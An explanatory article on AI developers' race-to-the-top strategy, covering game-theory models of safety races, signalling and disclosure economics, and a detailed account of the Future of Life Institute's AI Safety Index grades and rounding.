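# Competing on safety: the race-to-the-top strategy and public ratings of AI developers

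## What competing on safety means, and who grades the companies

In AI policy, a race to the top is competition in which each company's safety practices push its rivals to match or exceed them. In a race to the bottom, each company cuts its safety effort for fear of losing to rivals that cut theirs. Both terms refer to competition among frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has based much of the case for its existence on the hope of a race to the top. Since 2023, several outside bodies have also rated developers with grades, scores or ranks, which could make a good safety record worth competing for. The best-known ratings come from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies,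 and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management.

"Safety" in this debate mostly means preventing severe harms. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, thieves might steal the model, or an AI system might act against the wishes of the people running it.

### Why a developer might skimp

Safety work takes money and time. Specialists have to test a model for dangerous abilities, and filters that block dangerous answers also block some harmless ones. A company that delays a model to improve its safeguards also gives its rivals time to win customers. The developer bears this burden, but much of the harm from an accident or misuse would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Economists call such a harm an externality. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*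 (2022), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called AI "more fraught with market externalities" than a typical business.

His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, gave an example in the same interview. Suppose a developer thinks its new language model is unsafe and wants to do more research before releasing it. In an ordinary corporation, a shareholder could object that the delay loses money. Anthropic therefore registered as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives a company more protection from its shareholders when it puts a stated public purpose ahead of profit. Even with that protection, a careful company can reason that if it waits, a less careful rival will sell a similar model and the harm will come anyway. If every company reasons this way, they all cut corners and end up worse off than if they had all held back, a pattern game theorists call a prisoner's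 dilemma.

Anthropic had promised to delay models that might pose unacceptable risks. In February 2026 it rewrote the promise so that it no longer applies when the company believes it has no lead over competitors, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

Not everyone at Anthropic accepts the prisoner's dilemma as the right picture. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, rejected it in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. He thinks many people in the industry do not want to slow down, because they do not believe in the risks, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. If all the companies secretly wanted to slow down, they would need only a way to trust one another. But a company that thinks the danger is imaginary will go on as before, however carefully its rivals behave, unless safety measures become easy to adopt or neglecting them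 starts to hurt the company. Karnofsky favors making them easy to adopt. He thinks a developer can get large safety benefits for a small "safety tax", meaning the extra cost of building a model safely, and that other companies will then adopt the same measures.

### The idea and its origin

Anthropic's founding team of seven left OpenAI at the beginning of 2021. They wanted to do safety research on the largest models, so they had to build large models and join the contest that worried them. In March 2022, an interviewer for the Future of Life Institute asked how this fitted with a race towards ever more powerful AI. Dario Amodei's answer was one of the earliest first-hand statements of the strategy. He said Anthropic should not race ahead or stir up hype, but should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art" and be "a player in the space that sets a good example".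 He said it should also encourage others to set good examples, and that all of them should work together to "set positive norms for the field".

This early version has a leader and some followers, but it includes little explanation of why the followers would follow. Amodei also thought that one organisation could do only a limited amount.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the commercial race began before Anthropic had released Claude.

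In a 2023 statement of its core views, Anthropic said that research done in the name of safety must not speed up the release of dangerous technology. But it also said that if caution kept the most safety-minded researchers far behind the frontier, they would be studying the wrong systems, because large models behave differently from small ones in ways that are hard to predict. The company said it would soon commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to letting an independent organisation evaluate them. One reader commented on the statement to ask what releasing Claude to the public would achieve except to intensify the arms race.

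The commitments came in September 2023 as the Responsible Scaling Policy. It was an early safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic used the phrase "race to the top" when it announced the policy and explained how the policy might start one. The company had to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind, so it would need to solve the safety problem before it could continue. If every frontier developer adopted the same rule, their desire to win would drive safety research.

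Anthropic's founders have since given a fuller account that puts commercial success at the centre. In a recorded conversation among the co-founders, one of them reasoned that the more the company succeeds, the more reason rivals have to copy whatever made it succeed, so they will copy its safety work if that is the source of its success. The founders compared this to one car manufacturer building seat belts that everyone else can copy. In their view, a company that declined to build the technology would not have this effect, because it would not prove that anyone can build it safely. According to Amodei, a company must show that it can "do well on safety without sacrificing competitiveness". In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, he described the aim as an industry in which "everyone can be the good guy".

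The founders called this a bet and said it could go wrong. One recalled being reluctant to leave OpenAI, partly from doubt that more AI labs would be good for the world. The same founder also recalled arguing for a nonprofit that did only safety research.

*Two Anthropics*, by the commentator Dubach (2026), points out that to pull its rivals upward Anthropic has to stay at the frontier of a technology it calls dangerous, so the strategy works only if rivals copy it. Contrary to the founders, Dubach argues that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic's safety practices as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. Their response depends largely on why they think Anthropic succeeds. If customers choose Claude because it writes good code, a rival will work on its own model's coding and can ignore Anthropic's safety measures. The founders' argument therefore requires a connection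 between success and safety that competitors can see.

### Three channels

The founders' account runs together several different ways in which one company's care could spread. They are easier to judge apart.

The most direct way for a safety practice to spread is imitation, in which a rival adopts something like it. The founders knew that pride could discourage this. Amodei first discussed the idea behind the Responsible Scaling Policy in late 2022 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In the conversation with his co-founders, Amodei recalled that he and Christiano thought a third party should design the policy, because companies would be less likely to adopt one from a competitor. Christiano developed the concept, and Anthropic published its own version within a month or two of his announcing it. In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) counted the result as a success because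 OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted broadly similar frameworks.

Similar documents do not prove that the companies copied one another, however. Dubach notes that they were under much the same regulatory pressure and might have arrived at similar policies separately, which makes the claim of a race to the top harder to disprove than it looks. He proposes comparing how fast new capabilities spread from one developer to another with how fast safety practices do. If capabilities spread faster, he thinks the race to the top is mostly a story Anthropic tells about itself.

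Imitation is also voluntary, so it may never reach the least careful developer, who may be the one that matters most. *Don't rely on a race to the top* calls this the "adoption problem" and gives the example of Meta, which published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. Companies can also imitate a weaker policy as easily as a stronger one. When Anthropic loosened its policy in 2026, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

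Customers and staff can also push AI companies toward safety. Amodei listed both among the forces that would pull rivals along, since people choose where to work and customers sometimes have views about safety. Anthropic says in its list of company values, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, that building trustworthy systems is a shared responsibility "and the market agrees". This pressure could move even a rival that does not believe in the risks at all, since it too wants contracts and good engineers. But customers mostly pay for their own safety. A bank that buys a model wants it to keep client data private and make few mistakes, and it gains little from paying to make sure the model can't help a stranger make a pathogen. Recruitment may push companies away from safety as well as toward it, because some engineers would rather join whichever company seems likely to win.

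The last channel is law. A government sees what the most careful company already does and requires it of every company, including those that would never have copied it. In 2022, Daniela Amodei was surprised that AI faced almost no regulatory checks. Stripe, a payments company where she had worked, faced many under financial regulation even when it was hardly bigger than Anthropic was that year. An Anthropic employee who introduced *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* hoped for a race to the top in which "both companies and countries build off each others' ideas".

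Anthropic says that voluntary policies such as its own helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, all of which call for frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In the same review, it concedes that governments have moved slowly and that safety has gained little traction at the federal level in the United States. Of the three channels, only law can force the least careful developer to change, and it depends on politicians whom no AI company controls.

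### What a rating needs in order to work

All three channels depend on somebody knowing which companies are careful, but outsiders cannot see most safety work. Ratings are meant to provide that information. A rating can make AI safer only if it measures how careful companies are, reaches an audience, has consequences for the companies, and changes their conduct.

Measurement means that the score has to track something that lowers risk. Daniela Amodei complained in 2022 that the field had no common language for what to measure, which made it hard to set standards for "what safety even means". Four years later, Anthropic described a similar problem in its own testing. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory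 trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Outside raters usually have less information than the company's own testers.

For a safety rating to influence a developer, it must reach people who care about the score and can act on it, such as corporate buyers, job applicants, investors, legislators or the developer's own employees. If only AI safety researchers read it, it will reach people who mostly have an opinion already.

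Then the audience has to respond in a way that hurts or helps the company, which is the consequence link. One embarrassing news story does little harm to a business with billions of dollars in revenue. Losing a government contract does more harm, and so does a run of refusals from the researchers it most wants to hire.

Finally, the conduct link requires the company to respond by changing what it does. Whether it will depends a good deal on how expensive the change is compared with other ways of raising its score. Suppose a rater gives points for having a policy against the theft of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. A developer can earn those points by protecting its computers better, which is slow and expensive, or by writing a policy, which might take a few weeks. If both earn the same score, we should expect many developers to write the policy without improving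 their security.

Safety-washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", means gaining a reputation for safety through statements, documents or test scores that do not reflect lower risk. It happens when measurement fails, because the rater rewards something that has little to do with risk, or when conduct fails, because the company improves its appearance without changing its practice. It does not require dishonesty, since a company may sincerely believe in a policy that does very little. If the audience or the consequence link fails instead, nobody reads the grade or nobody acts on it, and the company gains no false reputation from it.

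New documents are not always safety-washing, though. A written policy gives employees and outsiders something to hold the company to. Anthropic's founders valued theirs partly for that reason, and said it could block a team's plans if the safety work was not done. Distinguishing such a policy from safety-washing requires evidence of what happened inside the company afterwards.

### The raters

Besides FLI and SaferAI, two other groups publish relevant ratings. Academics led from Stanford University score developers on how much they disclose, and MLCommons, an industry consortium that designs tests for AI systems, grades how models respond to hazardous requests. None of the four groups can force a company to open its records.

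| Rating | First edition | What it scores | Later editions include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index (Stanford and partners) | October 2023 | How much a developer discloses about how it builds its models and how people use them | May 2024, December 2025 |
| SaferAI ratings | October 2024 | A developer's risk management, going mainly by its published documents | 2025 |
| AI Safety Index (FLI) | December 2024 | A developer's safety practices, in the judgement of a panel of outside experts | July 2025, December 2025 |
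| AILuminate (MLCommons) | December 2024 | How often a model gives unsafe answers to hazardous requests | 2025 |

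## What formal models say about rivalry and safety

Game theorists were modelling races between AI developers almost a decade before the commercial race began. Their models are useful for showing which assumptions lead to a race to the bottom, and how those assumptions would have to change for a race to the top to be possible. They can't predict what OpenAI or Google DeepMind will do next, because they reduce a company to a few choices and payoffs.

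### A race with no prize for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

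A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. When the parameter μ is high, ability decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all n teams choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × se/μ. But if it would have won anyway, it has added ε to its own risk of disaster, for an average loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster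 is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. Putting μ = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
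| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always improves safety. Adding more teams usually makes safety worse, but it has the opposite effect when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners on safety. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

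The authors were surprised to find that teams can take more risks when they know more about their own and their rivals' capability. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Teams without this information have neither reason. This doesn't count against safety ratings, though, because ratings publish information about safety, not capability. Nobody in this model would act on safety information. The model has no customers, employees or regulators, so a team that takes precautions gains only a lower risk of its own disaster, and a race to the top can't start.

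### When rivals might slow down together

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, who were then all at OpenAI, asked what would make companies hold back together. Let p be the probability that a company gives to its rival being careful. The company should be careful too if

p × (payoff when both are careful) + (1 − p) × (payoff when it alone is careful)

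is larger than

p × (payoff when it alone cuts corners) + (1 − p) × (payoff when both cut corners).

Cooperation becomes more likely when companies trust each other more, gain more from all being careful, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by cutting corners alone, or lose more if they all cut corners. Customers, courts and regulators can change several of these payoffs. Askell and colleagues think this is the most likely reason that drug companies don't race to the bottom, even though they also profit from being early. An unsafe drug costs its maker more than an unsafe AI system costs its developer. They also say that their pessimistic analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which may turn out not to be true of AI.

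A recent model comes closer to the hope behind Anthropic's strategy. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. When more companies compete, each puts a larger share into speed. But if one company can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down as well, according to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago account of the work that quotes two of the researchers. The safer race can leave all the companies better off.

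In this model, the careful company's rivals slow down because the race has become less urgent, and nobody rewards the company for its reputation. Its commitment has to be believable, however, and a promise it can drop when it falls behind is a weak commitment. Above a certain number of competitors, companies keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so in Dziuda's words "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

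*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch and respond to each other. Each chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to the maximum. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, they restrain themselves, and when they are level at the threshold they advance only as fast as it rises. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, because each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out racing.

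Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. A company that can build capabilities internally and reveal them only at release can gain a larger lead before its rival reacts. The earlier finding that ignorance is safer differs because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. They can use information to decide how much to gamble, but they cannot respond later if a rival cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond, but only if they see the cheating. Real developers release models repeatedly, so the version with repeated choices seems the better guide. It suggests that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside a developer, could help by reporting on capabilities as well as safety.

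People in a laboratory race show some of the same behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A stylised game differs from running a company, but the finding casts some doubt on a strategy that depends on trailing developers copying the leader's caution.

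### A worked illustration

None of these models includes a reputation for safety that a company can fake. A small game with invented numbers can add one. Two developers each choose to be Careful or Fast. If they make the same choice, they split the market and earn 50 each. If one is Fast and the other Careful, the fast one earns 65 and the careful one 35. Without reputation, each developer earns 15 more by choosing Fast, whatever the other does, so both should choose Fast.

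Now suppose that customers and others pay a careful company a reputation premium of 20. A fast company can get the same premium by deception, and succeeds with probability f. One developer's expected payoffs are then:

| Its own choice | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 + 20 = 70 | 35 + 20 = 55 |
| Fast | 65 + 20f | 50 + 20f |

Careful is the better choice against a careful rival if 70 is more than 65 + 20f, and against a fast rival if 55 is more than 50 + 20f. Both conditions reduce to f < 0.25, so both companies choose Careful if deception works less than a quarter of the time. If it works more often, both choose Fast and earn less than if both had chosen Careful. At f = 0.4, for example, they earn 58 each instead of 70.

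With a premium of R, the condition becomes R × (1 − f) > 15, so a premium of 15 or less is never enough, even if nobody can be deceived. At 30, Careful wins if deception succeeds less than half the time, and at 60 the limit rises to three quarters.

The formula also shows how a popular rating could do harm. Suppose the premium is 20 and f is 0.2. Honest care is then worth 16 more than faking it, which is just enough to keep both companies from choosing Fast. A new rating draws more attention to safety and raises the premium to 30, but a company can score well with documents alone, so f rises to 0.6. The difference falls to 12, and both companies go back to Fast. A rater who wants to help should therefore look at how much a company gains from a grade it doesn't deserve.

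*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a similar game with a harsher penalty. Companies that ignore safety face some chance of exposure, and an exposed company earns nothing because nobody adopts its product. In practice, an exposed company would more likely lose a few contracts.

Trust doesn't matter in the basic illustration, because going fast gains 15 whatever the rival does. Suppose instead that a careful company facing a fast rival is left with 25, not 35, perhaps because the rival locks in customers. With f = 0.1, being careful still yields more than going fast if the rival is careful (70 versus 67), but less if the rival is fast (45 versus 52). A company should then be careful only if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above 0.7. A believable pledge, or a rating that shows a rival really is careful, could therefore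 lead both companies to be careful without raising the premium.

### What outsiders can find out

The value of f depends on what outsiders can see. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes the worst case, using second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls. Buyers then offer less, and more of the better cars leave the market.

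In the illustration this corresponds to f = 1, where careful and fast companies collect the same premium and Fast wins by the full 15. Unlike the good cars, which leave the market, a careful AI developer can stay and stop spending on the safety work that nobody sees. Even expert buyers would struggle to notice. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who can't judge the safety of aviation software.

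One remedy is a signal that careless companies can't profitably imitate. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), which applies Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling to environmental ratings, contrasts corporate statements with expensive physical changes such as refitting a factory. If a signal is no harder for bad companies to send than for good ones, they all send it and buyers can't use it to tell them apart. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI has made companies' claims about their own AI uninformative in this way, since almost anyone can now produce a sophisticated account cheaply. A well-written safety framework has the same weakness. Letting an evaluator look through internal records is a better signal, because a company with something to hide has more to lose from it.

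Another remedy relies on buyers being suspicious of silence. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why sellers might reveal their quality even when no law requires it. Suppose five developers have true safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If all stay silent, buyers assume each has the average score, 50, so the developer with 90 publishes its score. The average of the silent ones falls to 40, so the developer with 70 publishes too, followed by those with 50 and 30. Only the worst developer stays silent, and buyers can infer that it is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI, a rater would hardly need to investigate, since it could give low marks for unanswered questions and wait for developers to disclose.

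The argument assumes that publishing does the seller no harm, that nobody can lie, that each seller knows its own quality, and that buyers notice silence and assume the worst. All of these assumptions are doubtful in AI safety. Publishing the details of a security system can help thieves, and test results can reveal trade secrets. Suppose disclosure lowers each developer's payoff by 25 points. Those with 90 and 70 still publish. The one with 50 would end up with 25 if it published, but if it stays quiet it can pass for the average of the remaining three, which is 30. Unravelling stops there, and buyers can't tell a middling company from a terrible one. A developer may also not know how dangerous its model is, so another that knows and stays silent can be mistaken for one that doesn't know.

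Even an honest score can mislead if it covers only part of the work. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Milgrom modeled employees with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so an employer may do better with a flat wage than with a bonus. Suppose a rater can test whether a developer's model refuses hazardous requests, but can't see how well the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally. The more valuable the score becomes, the more reason managers have to move engineers from monitoring to refusals. This would raise the score but could also increase total risk.

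Rewarding a test result draws effort away from monitoring when the two compete for the same people and money. If better monitoring also improved the test result, the reward would encourage both. Raters can reduce the problem by covering more of the work or checking unpredictably, but they can't remove it while the most important safety work stays private.

### Why a laggard may stay behind

In the illustration, each careful company earned its 20 even when the other was careful too. In reality, the premium might go only to the company that looks safer than its rival. Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982) why competitors may prefer to differ in quality. When two companies offer the same quality, customers choose on price, and the companies undercut each other until the profit is gone. If one sells high quality and the other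 low, they serve different customers and can both charge more.

Suppose that the premium of 20 now goes only to a careful company whose rival is Fast, and that deception never works. If both companies are careful, they earn 50 each. If only one is careful, it earns 35 + 20 = 55 and its fast rival earns 65. Although the careful company's reputation is deserved, neither company has a reason to change, because either would drop to 50 if it alone switched.

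This outcome is fairly harmless when quality affects only the buyer, as with a cheap hotel. It is much worse for catastrophic risk, because a customer who pays extra for the careful developer's model is no safer from the less careful developer's model. A rating could strengthen the division by helping each kind of customer find the developer they prefer. It would make the less careful developer improve only if enough customers avoided low-rated companies altogether, or if the safety practice became so cheap that skipping it saved nothing.

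### Harm that falls on everyone

The central objection to the race to the top is that customers mostly pay for their own safety, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. Competition does seem able to produce the safety that buyers want. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. An agency faces penalties or loses reputation if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. The developer has weaker incentives than the agencies and may invest too little, because its fees don't capture all the benefit. The model excludes catastrophic risks, so these findings cover only everyday accidents.

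Some models of AI races avoid the objection by assuming that a disaster harms only the developer that cut corners. The main version of the model in *To regulate or not* (2019) does this. If the harm to the developer is large enough, self-interest might make companies careful. The paper acknowledges that others may suffer too, and covers that case in its supplementary material.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) separates the developer's loss from society's. If a technology is safe, its developer earns a profit of 1 and consumers gain C. If it is unsafe, society suffers harm D, of which the developer pays only its liability L. A developer with no competitors has the right incentives when L = D/(1 + C). If C = 1, D = 100 and L = 4, a company with only one chance to release, and no further testing, would release the technology if the probability of harm was below 20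 percent. Release would benefit society only if that probability was below about 2 percent. The two thresholds would match if the company expected to pay 50, but after a real catastrophe it might not have the money.

A company has some interest in avoiding a disaster that would destroy it too. We can add this to the illustration by removing the reputation premium and assuming that each fast company adds a separate probability d of a disaster that wipes out both companies' earnings. Against a careful rival, Fast earns 65 × (1 − d) and Careful earns 50, so Fast is more profitable until d reaches 23 percent. Against a fast rival, it is more profitable until d reaches 30 percent. Between those figures, either both companies race or both hold back, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. Below 23 percent, two companies interested only in profit will race, even when the risk is far higher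 than the public would accept.

Adding the premium back doesn't answer the objection if customers pay it only for their own safety. A developer could protect its customers, spend little on preventing a catastrophe, and still collect the whole 20 without deceiving anybody. For catastrophic risk, the result is the same as f = 1, and better information about the product wouldn't change it.

I think the objection defeats the simple version of the market argument, in which ordinary customers reward a careful developer and rivals follow. It does not defeat other versions, but they need further assumptions.

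### What would rescue the race to the top

The easiest assumption to defend is that some work protects both customers and other people. Security that keeps hackers away from a bank's data may also make the model harder to steal, and a model that reliably follows instructions is both more useful and easier to control. Where this holds, the premium customers pay for ordinary quality also funds protection against catastrophe. It won't fund expensive tests of whether a model could help make a weapon, unless somebody wants those tests for their own sake.

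That somebody could be a government, an insurer or an employee. A government loses when its citizens die, whichever company's model was responsible, and an engineer may refuse to work for a careless company because she doesn't want to help cause a disaster. Askell and colleagues note that motives other than profit usually push companies towards responsible development. The game works the same way whoever supplies the premium of 20, as long as they withhold it from a company that neglects catastrophic risk. We would need evidence about how such people behave to know whether they reward safety strongly enough.

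Companies also have to be rewarded for care taken before release. In Choi and colleagues' model with two competitors, a company that releases early and proves safe keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives. They point out that this extra share can represent a premium for proven safety. But a larger extra share makes a premature release more likely, because each company wants to be the first with a good record. So if customers trust whichever AI model has gone longest without an accident, they may encourage the haste that safety campaigners fear. Ratings could correct this by giving credit for tests and delays before release.

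Finally, fines may supplement reputation as a reason to be careful. Suppose f is 0.6 and the premium is 20. Being honestly careful is worth 8 more than faking it, but the gain from speed is 15, so both companies choose Fast. A law that imposed an expected fine of 8 on Fast would be enough to reverse that choice. Without a reputation premium, the expected fine would have to exceed 15. In the version where only the safer company earns a premium, an expected fine above 15 makes Careful the better choice for the laggard too.

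## Grading by expert panel: the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index covers a wider range of company practices than the other three ratings. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) collect evidence about each developer, and a panel of outside experts uses it to grade the developer from A+ to F. FLI published editions in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. It calls the index biannual, but no Winter 2026 edition had appeared by 4 December 2026, and FLI still presented the July edition as current.

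### How the panel makes a grade

The Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), graded nine companies on 37 indicators. An indicator is a topic on which FLI collects facts, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find safety flaws in its models. FLI groups the indicators into six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders |
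| Current Harms | 9 | Results on standard safety tests, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company's published policy identifies, measures and reduces severe risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, public statements and lobbying |

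The Safety Frameworks indicators come from SaferAI, but FLI's panel does its own scoring.

FLI chose companies mainly because their models ranked near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard, in April 2026. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, a French developer, was new to the list.

FLI's staff gathered what was public by 3 June 2026, including company policies, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions about matters companies seldom disclose, such as how whistleblowers can raise concerns and how independent the outside testers are. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

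The staff put all this into grading sheets for seven reviewers, most of them academics. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Reviewers grade only the domains they know well, and give each company one letter per domain. The sheets describe what each letter means. In Governance & Accountability, for example, a B means defined roles with minor gaps in enforcement, and an F means no credible system at all. But FLI doesn't fix how much each indicator counts, so one reviewer can base a governance grade mostly on a company's legal structure and another on how the company has treated whistleblowers.

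FLI then converts the letters to numbers. An A is worth 4, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, while a plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. A company's score in each domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. For example, if five reviewers give a company B, B-, C+, C+ and C in one domain, the average is 2.46, which FLI prints as a C+.

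Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, regardless of how many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within a domain, each of the four in Existential Safety would count for about 4.2 percent of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing for about 1.7 percent.

### Results of the four editions

The Future of Life Institute graded six companies in its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, seven in the summer 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, and eight in the following winter edition.

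| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
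| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Since December 2024 OpenAI has gained 0.96 points, Meta 0.67 and Anthropic 0.53. These gains are not a reliable measure of improving safety, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) changed the test. The first edition had 42 indicators, including one on carbon offsets that FLI later dropped. The panel had seven members in 2024, six in the summer of 2025 according to an FLI newsletter, then eight, then seven again. The two latest editions are the easiest to compare, because they share 35 indicators.

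### Reading the letters

The Summer 2026 grades by domain were:

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
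| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Averaging Anthropic's six letter grades gives (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55, but FLI published 2.66. FLI probably averages the exact domain scores and rounds down only when it converts them to letters. In 2024, when it published both scores and letters, it gave Anthropic a C+ in Risk Assessment for a score of 2.67, which is much closer to a B-.

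The overall letters follow the same rule, so a small change in score can lower a company's grade. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell further, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C. Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11 and kept its D-. Of the three, only OpenAI has a downward arrow on the scorecard.

News coverage mostly repeats the letter grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* correctly reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. OpenAI's lead had grown from 0.23 to 0.27 since the two companies' earlier grades of C+ and C, but a reader comparing only the letters would think that Google DeepMind had caught up.

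If FLI rounded to the nearest letter grade instead, six of the nine companies would get higher grades. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI would keep its C+, and xAI and DeepSeek would pass with a D-. So FLI's statement that no company scored above a C+ depends on its rounding.

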